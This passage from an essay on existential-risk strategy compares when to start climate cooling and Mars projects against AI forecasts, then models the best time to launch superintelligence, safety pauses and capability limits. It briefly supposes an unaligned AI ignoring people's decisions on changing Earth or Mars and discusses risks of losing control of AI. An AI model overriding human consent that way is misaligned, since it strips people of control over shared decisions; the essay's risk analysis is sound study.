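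*The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) describes three nearer stages. First, AI tells human workers what to do, often better than their managers could, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers. Forethought estimates that, with today's physical technology and AI doing all the thinking, robots and the factories that make them could double about once a year. In the last stage, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks, as some living things do. Musk predicts that industry on the Moon and Mars will grow much faster than by doubling every year, until it meets natural limits (Rochefort, 2026, *Jusqu'à ce que l'on atteigne les limites naturelles*).

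Annual doubling is enough to change the dates for Mars. Suppose a few ships land 1,000 tonnes of robots and equipment that can make its own weight in new equipment every year. After ten years there would be about a million tonnes, the amount of cargo Musk thinks a self-sufficient city needs. After a little over eleven, the factories could produce 2.5 million tonnes of metal rods a year. Launching and landing the ships adds about three years, and warming the planet takes another ten years of releasing particles, so *d* is about 15 years for a city and 25 for a warmer planet. If each doubling takes five years instead of one, the city takes more than 50 years.

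Energy is the clearest example of a limit that better thinking does not remove. Giving Mars as much oxygen as the Earth has at sea level, by splitting water, takes about as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches Mars in 20 years. The world would need roughly 20,000 years to use that much at its present rate. Plants that stored a thousandth of the sunlight, about as much as plants on Earth do, would also need some 20,000 years, and somebody would have to bury them, because rotting would use up the oxygen again. To finish in a century, an AI would have to command 200 times as much energy as the world uses today. Machines that could dismantle Mercury could certainly make the oxygen, since dismantling Mercury takes more than 100,000 times as much energy, but finishing that quickly depends on whether such machines can exist.

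Waste heat limits growth on Earth. The world uses about 20 terawatts of energy. If that doubled every year for seven years, it would exceed 2,500 terawatts, or about 5 watts per square metre of the planet's surface. That is more than the warming effect of all the pollution people have added so far (roughly 3 watts per square metre). An industrial explosion could bring back the problem that climate engineering is supposed to solve, unless the industry moved into space or ran on sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway. On Mars, some of the heat would help warm the planet.

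There are also limits on how fast some chemical and biological steps can go. Engineers can heat a polar ice cap, but the heat still takes time to travel down through ice and soil. Ships to Mars would still have to wait for the planets to line up, or burn much more fuel. Experiments can be slow for a similar reason. An AI might have predicted that the soil in Biosphere 2 would use up its oxygen, but settlers would still want to see a sealed habitat run for ten years before they trusted their children to it.

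The last limit is consent, because countries would have to agree on what temperature the Earth should be and who may change Mars. Alignment can make *d* longer, since an aligned AI would have to wait until people had decided, or had at least chosen a procedure for deciding, while an unaligned AI could ignore them.

### Applying the test

The next table uses these estimates. The values of *d* for cooling are guesses, since an AI could design an aircraft quickly but somebody would still have to build a fleet. The value for oxygen assumes the century-long schedule and the enormous supply of energy it requires.

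| Project | *D*, without AI | *d*, with AI | Starting now finishes sooner if AI is further away than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling with modified airliners | 5 years | 2 years | 3 years |
| Cooling with new aircraft | 15 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| Self-sufficient Mars settlement | 40 to 100 years | 15 years | 25 to 85 years |
| Warming Mars by about 30 °C | 50 to 110 years | 25 years | 25 to 85 years |
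| Breathable air on Mars | 1,000 years or more | 100 years | 900 years or more |

Ord's median date for AI's arrival is about 12 years away, Erdil's is about 14 and Patel's latest date is about 4. Cooling with modified airliners would be ready before all three dates, though only just before Patel's, but not if AI arrives in one year, which Christiano considers possible. New aircraft would be ready before Ord's and Erdil's medians but not before Patel's date. They would still be cheap insurance for the government with $300 billion, because developing them would cost only a few billion.

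The Mars settlement fails on all three dates. It still has some chance of finishing before AI arrives, because Ord's range is so wide. If the 20 per cent of his forecast outside the 80 per cent range is split evenly between earlier and later dates, there is about a 10 per cent chance that AI is more than a century away. A smooth curve through his figures gives perhaps a 30 per cent chance that it is more than 25 years away. On that curve, an early start would have about a 30 per cent chance of finishing first under Musk's most optimistic estimate of 40 years, and little more than a 10 per cent chance under his slower estimate of 100 years.

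The settlement is less likely to be ready in time if it is meant as a refuge during AI's arrival, because it would have to be finished before AI arrives, not just before AI could build one. On the same curve, the chance that AI is more than 40 years away is about one in four. Even a settlement finished in time might not protect anyone from a superintelligence.

AI would arrive before Mars had breathable air on every forecast, including the latest dates that Ord considers plausible. The government should not start oxygenating Mars to finish sooner, and doing so would be wrong even if AI were five centuries away.

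Cutting emissions and protecting people from heat bring benefits every year, so neither has to be finished before AI arrives to be worthwhile. Their value still depends on when it arrives. If an aligned AI could cheaply remove carbon dioxide from the air in 2030, avoiding a tonne of emissions today would spare people only a few years of extra warming, compared with more than 30 years if that became possible in 2060.

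In every project, some steps would take AI as long as they take people. For such a step *d* equals *D*, so it passes the test however soon AI arrives, and starting now brings it forward by the full *T* years. Examples include long-running habitat trials and continuous measurements of the stratosphere. If governments need eight years to agree on rules for cooling and AI cannot speed them up, starting the talks early is worth more than starting work on the aircraft early.

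So the government should divide each project into steps before it applies the test. It can begin the slow observations and negotiations, most of which are cheap, and postpone building the mines and factories. If AI turns out to be an excellent negotiator, or to need far fewer trials than people do, the early start will have wasted a little money.

The figures for *D* are probably somewhat too high. They assume no help from AI, but engineers already use it, and systems weaker than superintelligence might shorten the design of an aircraft or a habitat by years. This help strengthens the case for starting early if it comes long before *T*, but if it comes only a year or two before, the project will be hardly any further along when superintelligence arrives.

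### What would settle the dispute

Some of this disagreement should be resolved within about four years, since Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027 and Patel expects it by 2030. Erdil's predictions for 2027 are more modest. He expects AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam, and AI that can control robots well enough to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. The prediction about robots matters more for planetary engineering, because it bears on *d* as well as *T*.

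Ordinary tests of AI may be less useful than they were. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Repeating METR's study of Anthropic every year would be more informative. If AI does a growing share of the research and the speed-up rises from 2x to 4x and then to 8x, the feedback loop that Kokotajlo expects is probably real. If the speed-up stays near 2x while AI's share keeps growing, something else is holding research back, and Erdil's date looks more plausible.

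For *d*, the most useful number is the time a robot factory takes to produce another robot factory, including the machines that make its parts. Nobody can measure this yet, but the share of factory work that robots do without human help would be an early sign. The Mars projects also have their own milestones. Starship has to transfer fuel between ships in orbit and land cargo on Mars, and somebody has to keep a sealed habitat running for years. Ansari and colleagues want wind-tunnel experiments at Martian air pressure, which would show how easily particles rise again after settling on the ground.

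*T* could also be short while *d* is long. AI might surpass every human expert by 2030 while a nuclear power station still took ten years to build. In that case *d* would be nearly as long as *D*, and much ordinary engineering would have been worth starting in 2026 after all.

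## How the order changes the total risk, and how long AI should wait

Governments and AI companies have some control over when superintelligence arrives. They can speed it up so it arrives before another dangerous technology, or delay it while researchers make it safer. Either choice changes humanity's chance of survival, even if the same technologies eventually arrive.

### Two dangerous steps

Suppose that launching superintelligence carries a 20 per cent one-off risk of killing everyone, and molecular nanotechnology carries a 5 per cent risk when it arrives. If neither technology affects the other, the chance of surviving both is 80 per cent of 95 per cent, or 76 per cent, whichever comes first.

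But an aligned superintelligence might help people defend themselves against nanotechnology. Suppose it would cut that risk from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. If AI comes first, the chance of surviving both steps is then 0.80 × 0.99 = 0.792. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance is 0.95 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the risk from AI when its turn comes. This is higher only if *p* is below about 16.6 per cent. So AI should go first unless going second would cut its risk by at least 3.4 percentage points.

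Going second could make AI safer even if nanotechnology did nothing for alignment, because researchers would have more time. Suppose nanotechnology will arrive in ten years unless somebody delays it, and alignment research takes one percentage point off AI's risk each year. The government with $300 billion might then compare three plans:

| Plan | Risk from AI | Risk from nanotechnology | Chance of surviving both |
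|---|---|---|---|
| Launch AI now, nanotechnology later | 20% | 1% | 79.2% |
| Nanotechnology in ten years, then AI | 10% | 5% | 85.5% |
| Hold nanotechnology back, launch AI in ten years | 10% | 1% | 89.1% |

The first plan has the better order but the worst result, because researchers lose ten years. The third has the better order and the extra time, but it works only if somebody can hold nanotechnology back.

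### Why Bostrom puts superintelligence before nanotechnology

In 2002, Bostrom wanted superintelligence to come before advanced nanotechnology, and he defended the same order in *Superintelligence* in 2014. McAleese explains the reasoning in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022). If an aligned superintelligence comes first, it can help people through every later step, so the only large risk they face without its help is the risk from AI. If it comes last, they also face all the other risks unaided.

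The advantage of building AI first grows with the number of dangerous technologies. With three like the one in the example, the chance of surviving everything is about 78 per cent if AI comes first and 69 per cent if it comes last, assuming AI's own risk stays at 20 per cent.

McAleese objects to that last assumption. Rushing to build AI first leaves less time to solve alignment, which could cancel the benefit or even raise the total risk. McAleese would rather slow the other dangerous technologies, as in the third plan, though this would need a lot of cooperation between countries.

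One technology may also lead to another, which Bostrom's book calls a "technology coupling". Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to produce powerful computers, and somebody might use them to build a superintelligence soon afterwards. The second plan would then lose its ten years of extra research. If AI's risk were still 20 per cent, the chance of surviving both technologies would return to 76 per cent. If cheap computers let more careless developers build AI and raised its risk to 25 per cent, the chance would be only 71 per cent.

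The coupling also works in the other direction, since a superintelligence would probably invent nanotechnology quickly. That is less worrying if the superintelligence is aligned, because it could help with the defences.

A government should therefore ask what each of its projects will make easier to build. Aircraft that spread reflective particles do almost nothing to speed up AI, but a Mars programme run by SpaceX might speed it up a lot, given the company's plans for AI.

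### The best time to launch

The three plans left out background risk. Let *h* be the chance each year that some catastrophe other than AI destroys humanity. Let AI's risk start at *p*₀ and fall by a proportion *k* each year as alignment research advances, so that the risk after *t* years is *p* = *p*₀e^(−*kt*). If an aligned superintelligence would remove the background risk, the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is e^(−*ht*) × (1 − *p*).

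Another year of waiting loses about *h*(1 − *p*) to background risk and gains about *kp* because AI has become safer. People should wait as long as the gain is larger, and launch when the two are equal. That happens when

*p* = *h*/(*h* + *k*).

Damon Binder worked out this balance in 2021, in a model that Bostrom describes as minimalist. If AI's risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 5 per cent of its value each year, and the background risk is 0.2 per cent a year, the best time to launch is after about 33 years, when AI's risk has fallen to about 3.8 per cent.

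| Wait | Chance of surviving the wait | Risk from AI at launch | Overall chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20% | 80.0% |
| 10 years | 98.0% | 12.1% | 86.1% |
| 20 years | 96.1% | 7.4% | 89.0% |
| 33 years | 93.6% | 3.8% | 90.0% |
| 50 years | 90.5% | 1.6% | 89.0% |
| 100 years | 81.9% | 0.1% | 81.8% |

The first ten years of waiting add 6 percentage points and the next 23 add only 4. Launching after 20 years or after 50 is only one point worse than launching on the best date. So a government would not need to know the best date exactly, which helps because nobody can measure *k* or *h*.

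If the background risk were half as large, the best wait would be about 46 years and the overall chance of survival would be 93.6 per cent. Projects that lower background risk therefore allow more time for alignment, but most of their benefit comes directly from the lower risk. At that lower risk, launching after 33 years would still give a 93.0 per cent chance of survival, so waiting the extra 13 years adds only about half a percentage point.

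Doubling the speed of alignment progress would also raise the chance to 93.6 per cent, with a wait of 23 years. In this model the best possible result depends only on the ratio of *h* to *k*, so halving one is exactly as good as doubling the other. The government's choice between alignment and its other projects then depends on which change costs less.

On Ord's estimate, climate change poses a risk of 1 in 1,000 over a century, which adds only about 0.001 per cent a year to *h*. Removing that risk would lengthen the best wait by about five weeks and raise the chance of survival by 0.03 percentage points. Removing the risk from engineered pandemics, which Ord put at 1 in 30 over the century, would lengthen the wait by three and a half years and raise the chance of survival by about one percentage point. A refuge on Mars could also lower background risk, but by Musk's older estimate it would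 take at least 40 years to become self-sufficient, which is longer than the 33-year wait.

Climate change could do more damage through *k*. McAleese suggests that war or severe climate change could make countries less willing to cooperate, and that people suffering from a worse climate might be desperate enough to try any technology that promised relief. If these effects slowed progress on AI safety by a tenth, the chance of survival would fall by about 0.6 percentage points, about twenty times the direct effect. Nobody knows whether a tenth is realistic, but the possible slowdown is a better argument for doing climate work early than the claim that warming might kill everyone.

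### McAleese's estimates

McAleese thought that a superintelligence launched in 2022 would have had about a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. By Ord's estimates, the background risks from nature, nuclear war and environmental damage total about 0.003 per cent a year. A year of delay would therefore remove about 300 times as much risk as it added.

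If those were the only other dangers, humanity could wait for centuries. But new technologies pose the larger danger. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other dangers from human activity, including unforeseen ones, add up to about 8 per cent over the century, close to his 10 per cent for AI. McAleese concludes that speeding up AI might reduce the total risk if these other risks are increasing or are higher than the risk from AI.

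That doesn't quite follow, because we need to compare *yearly* risks. Eight per cent over a century averages about 0.08 percentage points a year, only a twelfth of what McAleese expects a year of alignment research to remove. These estimates therefore favour waiting until alignment research slows down a great deal. The exception is a danger concentrated in a short period. If a cheap method of making pandemic viruses were about to spread next year, launching AI just before that happened could be much safer than launching it just after.

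All of these figures are guesses. McAleese calls the estimate of alignment progress very uncertain, and argues only that it is probably within a factor of ten of the truth. If the true figure were a tenth as large, it would about equal the 0.08 points, and there would be almost no case for delay.

### The danger that progress stops

If people wait, they might also lose the ability to build an aligned AI at all. In *Why safety is not safe*, RWallace (2009) imagines a librarian a thousand years from now who travels by horse and cart and reads that people once flew to the Moon. The earlier civilisation declined for reasons nobody understands, rather than being destroyed by war or plague. Humanity eventually dies out on a warming Earth.

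RWallace cites the example of China, whose fleets reached East Africa in the fifteenth century but had vanished by the sixteenth, for political reasons that historians still debate. Other civilisations kept exploring. RWallace fears that a globalised world may have no outsiders left to continue if it stops, and concludes that people need better technology as soon as possible.

Readers replied that this was an empirical question about how likely stagnation is compared with an AI disaster. Some thought running out of fossil fuels could end industrial civilisation for good, while others expected people to find substitutes as prices rose. One reader estimated a less than 1 per cent chance that scarce resources would halve incomes in many rich countries within fifty years.

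In the best-wait model, the risk of permanent stagnation belongs in *h*, along with the risks from asteroids and pandemics. It is a reason not to wait forever, but it is a reason to hurry only if its yearly chance is large compared with the progress in AI safety. The case of China is weak evidence that the chance is so large, because China later built ships and spacecraft.

### Bostrom's calculation for people alive today

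In a 2026 paper that compares superintelligence to heart surgery, Bostrom makes a similar calculation to answer a different question. He asks when to launch superintelligence if all that matters is how long and how well the people alive today will live. He leaves future generations for later work, so his calculation treats human extinction as exactly as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive.

Bostrom first compares launching immediately with never launching. The average person is a little over 30 and can expect to live to about 73, which leaves roughly 40 years. He supposes that medicine could, after a successful launch, keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a chance *x* of killing everyone, the expected remaining lifespan is (1 − *x*) × 1,400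 years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below about 97 per cent.

The 97 per cent limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence would give people only 20 extra years, the same calculation puts the limit at 33 per cent. The 97 per cent also depends on comparing launching now with never launching, although people could launch later.

When Bostrom allows for waiting, his rule is similar to the one above. The best time to launch is when AI's risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *k*), where *m*₀ is people's ordinary yearly chance of dying (2.5 per cent), *m*₁ is that chance after a successful launch (0.07 per cent), and *k* is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk each year. If *k* is 5 per cent, the threshold is about 32 per cent, compared with 3.8 per cent in the earlier example. A starting risk of 20 per cent is already below Bostrom's threshold,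 so under his formula it is best to launch immediately, whereas in the earlier example it was best to wait 33 years.

Nearly all of this difference comes from what counts as a loss during the wait. In the earlier example, people lose only if humanity is destroyed, which has a 0.2 per cent chance of happening each year. In Bostrom's calculation, they also lose whenever somebody dies of cancer or old age, and that happens to 2.5 per cent of them each year. Bostrom's formula gives these best delays:

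| Yearly cut in AI's risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% | Starting risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | 14 years | 31 years |
| 5% | none | 9 years | 18 years | 21 years |
| 20% | 3 years | 7 years | 9 years | 10 years |
| 50% | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years | 5 years |

Long delays make sense only when the starting risk is very high and progress in reducing it is fairly slow. If progress is fast, researchers soon finish most of the work, so a short delay is enough. If progress is extremely slow, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls.

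Other assumptions change the delays without making them very long. With a starting risk of 50 per cent and a yearly cut of 5 per cent, the best delay is 9 years. If people value each later year of life 3 per cent less than the one before, the delay rises to about 15 years. If they also expect life after a successful launch to be twice as good, it falls to about 6. Bostrom also allows for caution, since few people would toss a coin to decide whether they live twice as long or die immediately, and this lengthens the delays somewhat.

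### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Researchers' progress will probably be uneven. Bostrom expects it to be moderate until developers have a system capable enough to launch, because researchers can't test the system before it exists. He then expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress as they study the system and use it in their research, followed by about a year of fairly fast progress. After that, he expects progress to slow because they will have solved the easier problems.

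A pause is therefore most valuable just after the system becomes available and before it is widely used. In most of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause at that point lasts a few months or a few years. In many of them it is also worth speeding up development to reach that point sooner, a combination Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one case where the system would normally take five years to build, the best plan is to speed up development enough to launch after 1.3 years.

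He also considers tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail. With such tests, people should launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, instead of choosing a date in advance. The tests in his model can identify a terrible system but usually can't distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. They are useful only if the decision-maker is willing to act on a bad result.

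Better medicine would make waiting for AI less risky. Bostrom says that if doctors learned to slow age-related decline by 90 per cent, people would face no more risk of death during a 50-year wait than they do today during a wait of less than 10 years. In his calculation, research on ageing would therefore allow more time for alignment, much as preventing pandemics does in Binder's.

People who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable. Bostrom therefore thinks giving extra weight to the worst-off would shorten the best delay.

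He doesn't conclude from these results that governments should speed up AI. No one controls when it arrives, and an attempt to delay it could go wrong. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. If computers kept improving during a pause, AI might advance suddenly when the pause ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent. He sees fewer such dangers when the leading company uses its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. But the leading companies are only a few months apart, so the pause would be short.

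### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the paper's attitude reckless. He finds it odd that Bostrom, who did so much to draw attention to future generations, leaves them out at such a moment. He also expects policymakers to take the paper as advice to hurry, and accuses Bostrom of preparing the excuse that he only worked out what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first.

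Häggström also objects that the calculation mostly ignores what people want. He expects that few ordinary people would accept even a 1 per cent risk of extinction in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom could reply that they haven't thought it through, but Häggström considers that extremely paternalistic. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and notes that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent.

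Readers who debated the paper online made similar points. Many people want their children to have happy lives, want humanity to continue after they die, or want to live in a world they can understand, and years of life don't measure any of this. Bostrom replied that he had discussed concern for children, which favours waiting, but that people also care about their parents, which favours hurrying. He agreed that the wish for the world not to end needs a separate analysis.

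Some called it sociopathic to consider only people alive today. Bostrom answered that considering only them could be one part of a plausible moral view, though he doesn't endorse it as the whole of morality, and that it is useful to work out what each part implies. He added that governments in practice care much more about their present citizens than about people who might live in the distant future. One critic agreed that governments don't care about the two groups equally, but said this is very different from not minding if humanity ends.

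Even a small concern for future generations makes the wait much longer. One commenter suggested that people might give up 10 per cent of their own life expectancy for the sake of everyone who comes later. If AI's risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, they would then wait about 22 years instead of 9, and the risk at launch would be about 16 per cent instead of 32. This is a strong objection, because many people make sacrifices of that size for their own children.

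Another reader noticed a footnote in which Bostrom lets the risk mean the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a launch that was certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years would be about as good as no launch. Hardly anyone would accept that. The 97 per cent threshold doesn't allow for caution, and Bostrom's version that does would set a lower limit.

Critics also complained that the paper underrates other ways to save people now alive. Better medicine might greatly extend their lives without superintelligence, and preserving their brains after death might let later technology revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would lengthen the best delay. He thought preservation might already work but noted that almost nobody uses it, and he said medical research on ageing had been slow. AI short of superintelligence might speed up that research,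 which he saw as one more reason to pause late.

### What a pause is worth

All these calculations assume that safety research works. If *k* is zero, waiting only adds background risk, and the best time to launch is immediately or never. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines what a regulator can promise when nobody knows how productive safety research is.

Gan's figures describe a scenario, not a forecast, and use judgements from the AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo works. In the scenario, an AI company takes 18 months to get from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, there is a 75 per cent chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI during that time. A month of safety research at the usual level reduces all later risk by 8.3 per cent.

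If the company pauses for a year at the start, moves the computing power from capability research to safety research, and then continues at its original pace, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 15 per cent. But if safety research achieved nothing, a rule that limited capability research enough to delay the final system by a year would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company would spend longer running dangerous models.

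The one exception is an early 12-month pause during which computing power keeps growing. The company then gets through the most dangerous stages faster than it would have without the pause, and the chance of catastrophe falls by 4.72 points even if researchers learn nothing. This works only if going faster does not make each step more dangerous, and many people who worry about pauses would dispute that assumption.

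A regulator might want to promise limits on both the danger in any month and the delay, so that a rival country doesn't take the lead. Gan limits the danger to roughly 1.6 per cent a month for each of three companies and the delay to one year. To meet the limit on danger, researchers would have to halve the danger from the final model nearly six times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so they need at least 17 of the 30 months available. If research were only half as productive, they would need 34 months, and no rule could meet both limits.

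Gan also finds a plan that keeps both if research is at least 69 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes. The company spends a year on safety research alone and then repeats its original development path. By then it has four times as much computing power, so capability research needs a much smaller share and the rest can go to safety. If research is only 69 per cent as productive, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services.

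The scenario only partly supports Bostrom's advice to pause late. Under Gan's main assumptions, the best time for a year-long pause is right at the start. A later pause is clearly better only if research on stronger models is more productive and earlier findings also go out of date. If research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best pause starts after about nine months and leaves a 27 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 30 per cent for a pause at the start. Gan and Bostrom disagree less than this suggests, because Gan's scenario starts only once AI can do all software engineering.

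### The waits and limits proposed in November 2026

Häggström worried that Bostrom's paper would encourage Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, to press ahead. But by September, Amodei (2026) was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers and governments can change the size of the risk. He has also proposed legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists Amodei's five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier as a whole.

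The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic has set itself a 14-day wait for now. Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

These waits are much shorter than the 33 years in the earlier example. If research cuts AI's risk by 5 per cent a year, waiting 90 days would lower a 20 per cent risk by a quarter of a percentage point. But at the speed of progress in Gan's scenario, 90 days would cut the later danger by more than a fifth, and 14 days would cut it by about 4 per cent. A company would also have to wait again with each new model, so the delays would add up. The proposal makes most sense if Bostrom is right that the first months with a new system are unusually productive for safety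 research.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, instead of setting a fixed wait. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that companies would have to show that their safeguards work before crossing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman also warn that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding.

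This is closer to Bostrom's rule of waiting for good test results than to a launch date. If safety research is slow, the wait gets longer, whereas a 90-day wait ends regardless of what researchers have found. But nobody can say how long the delay will be, and a company that expects its rivals to ignore the limits has little reason to keep to them.

The companies would also need to agree on how to measure capability. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki has suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity could show that a model had reached a limit, but not whether the model was safe enough to go further, since two models that predict text equally well can have very different goals. Somebody would still have to decide which safeguards were good enough, and Bostrom doubts that regulators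 could write such standards precisely.

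## Whether any of these projects would bring lasting safety

The formula for the best time to launch superintelligence was based on the assumption that an aligned superintelligence would permanently remove background risk. People who want to settle other planets often assume that a settlement there would do the same. The largest claims for both projects depend on this assumption, because saving humanity this century is worth far more if nothing destroys it in the next.

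The astronomer Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils", in which a civilisation can destroy itself but has not yet learned to control its technology. *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves* (Ord, 2020) compares it to a narrow ledge on a cliffside, which humanity reached in 1945 with nuclear weapons. Ord puts the risk at about 1 in 100 last century and 1 in 6 this century. If it stayed at 1 in 6 per century, humanity would have only a 16 per cent chance of surviving ten centuries.

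### Thorstad's model

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad asks what work on existential risk is worth if the danger never ends. His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, assumes that every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*, and that each century humanity survives has the same value, *v*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which is only 4*v* at a risk of 20 per cent per century but 999*v* at 0.1 per cent.

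If a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and has no effect on later centuries, the gain is *f* × *v*, however high *r* is. For example, if *r* is 20 per cent and *f* is 10 per cent, the risk falls from 20 to 18 per cent, so the chance of surviving the century rises by 2 percentage points. Survival is worth 5*v* (this century plus the four that people can expect after it), so the gain is 2 per cent of 5*v*, or 0.1*v*. If *r* were 2 per cent, the same proportional cut would add only 0.2 points, but survival would be worth ten times as much, so the gain would still be 0.1*v*.

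In this model, work on existential risk is no more valuable when the risk is high, though many people assume it is. A high risk this century gives the project more to prevent, but a high risk in every later century makes survival less valuable, and the two effects cancel exactly.

Now suppose the risk falls to 0.1 per cent from the next century on. The project still adds 2 percentage points, but survival is now worth 1,000*v*, so the gain is 20*v*, or 200 times as much. The gain shrinks quickly if the dangerous period lasts longer or the later risk is higher:

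| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2*v* | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 20*v* | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* |
| 0.01% | 200*v* | 160*v* | 82*v* | 27*v* | 3*v* |

Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend, it makes sense to spend a lot on surviving it. If it lasts for a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

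But even 0.1*v* is a great deal. If ten billion people live in a century, it is worth roughly a billion lives, and a government that bought it for $300 billion would pay $300 per life. If the money cut the risk by only a hundredth instead of a tenth, the price would be $3,000 per life. That is close to the cost of saving a life through the best health charities, which Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) put at about £2,500 in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*. Thorstad accepts that reducing existential risk may be valuable, but denies that it is astronomically more valuable than everything else, unless the danger is about to end.

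Thorstad's critics reply that nobody has to be sure the danger will end. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that people should allow a real chance that the risk will fall to almost zero. If there is a 10 per cent chance that it falls to 0.1 per cent next century, and it otherwise stays at 20 per cent, the project is worth about 2.1*v*. A commenter on *existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an earlier version of Thorstad's argument, adds that even 0.01 per cent is not very low, since humanity would have practically no chance of lasting ten billion years. If the risk fell to one in a billion per century, the project would be worth 20 million *v*, so even a one in a million chance of reaching that level would be worth 20*v*.

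The arithmetic is right, but the answer then depends on a probability that nobody can estimate to within a factor of a thousand. The arithmetic also raises the value of any work that helps people survive this century, whether or not that work would itself end the danger. The government with $300 billion still has to work out what could make the risk fall so far.

### Other planets and greater wisdom

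Thorstad doubts that settling other planets could bring lasting safety soon. On Ord's estimates, natural disasters and climate change together make up only about 0.1 percentage points of a total risk of 16.7 per cent. Most of the rest comes from AI and engineered pandemics, which could also reach people on Mars. Settling other star systems might help more. The astronomer Milan Ćirković points out that if nothing can travel faster than light, people in distant systems may have years to prepare for a catastrophe that begins elsewhere. But interstellar settlement is many millennia away. If the risk is 20 per cent per century, humanity has about a 1 per cent chance of lasting two millennia, so something else would have to make the world much safer first.

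Sagan thought the real problem was that humanity had become powerful without becoming wise. Ord hopes that humanity can learn virtues such as patience and unity, even if individuals change little. Thorstad finds this too vague. He argues that if a country with 5 per cent of the world's population began to act for everybody, it would have 20 times as many people to protect, so it might take existential risk 20 times as seriously. That would be a big improvement, but far smaller than the fall in risk that Ord needs.

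This calculation leaves out what may be the main benefit of unity. Countries that trusted one another would have less reason to race to build superintelligence or to keep nuclear weapons ready to launch. Thorstad's doubts about patience are harder to answer. Some governments have appointed commissioners to speak for future generations, but voters may reject any government that is much more patient than they are.

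### Growing wealth

Thorstad thinks one of the best arguments for expecting the danger to end is economic. As people get richer, a bigger house or another holiday adds less to their lives, and they have more to lose if they die, so they become willing to pay more for safety. In 2020 Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that existential risk would rise at first as economies grew, but would later fall for this reason. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, and some expect pollution to follow it.

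*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models a planner who decides what share *x* of possible consumption, *A*, people will enjoy. They give up the rest for safety, for example by paying to detect pandemics or leaving dangerous technologies unused. The yearly risk is proportional to *A*^α*x*^β, so it rises with technology and falls when people give up more consumption. If β is larger than α, people can make the world safer without becoming poorer by putting all further growth into safety.

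In their illustration, the risk is about 0.1 per cent a year today and starts to fall around 2050, and humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of never suffering a catastrophe of its own making. Their formulas imply that the yearly risk eventually halves about every 170 years. Even this slow decline is enough to give humanity a chance of avoiding such a catastrophe forever, because the risks of all future years add up to a finite total. But it requires enormous sacrifices, with the share of possible consumption that people keep for themselves halving about every 60 years.

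The result depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, the risk falls too slowly and a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite evidence that the value of extra consumption falls faster than that.

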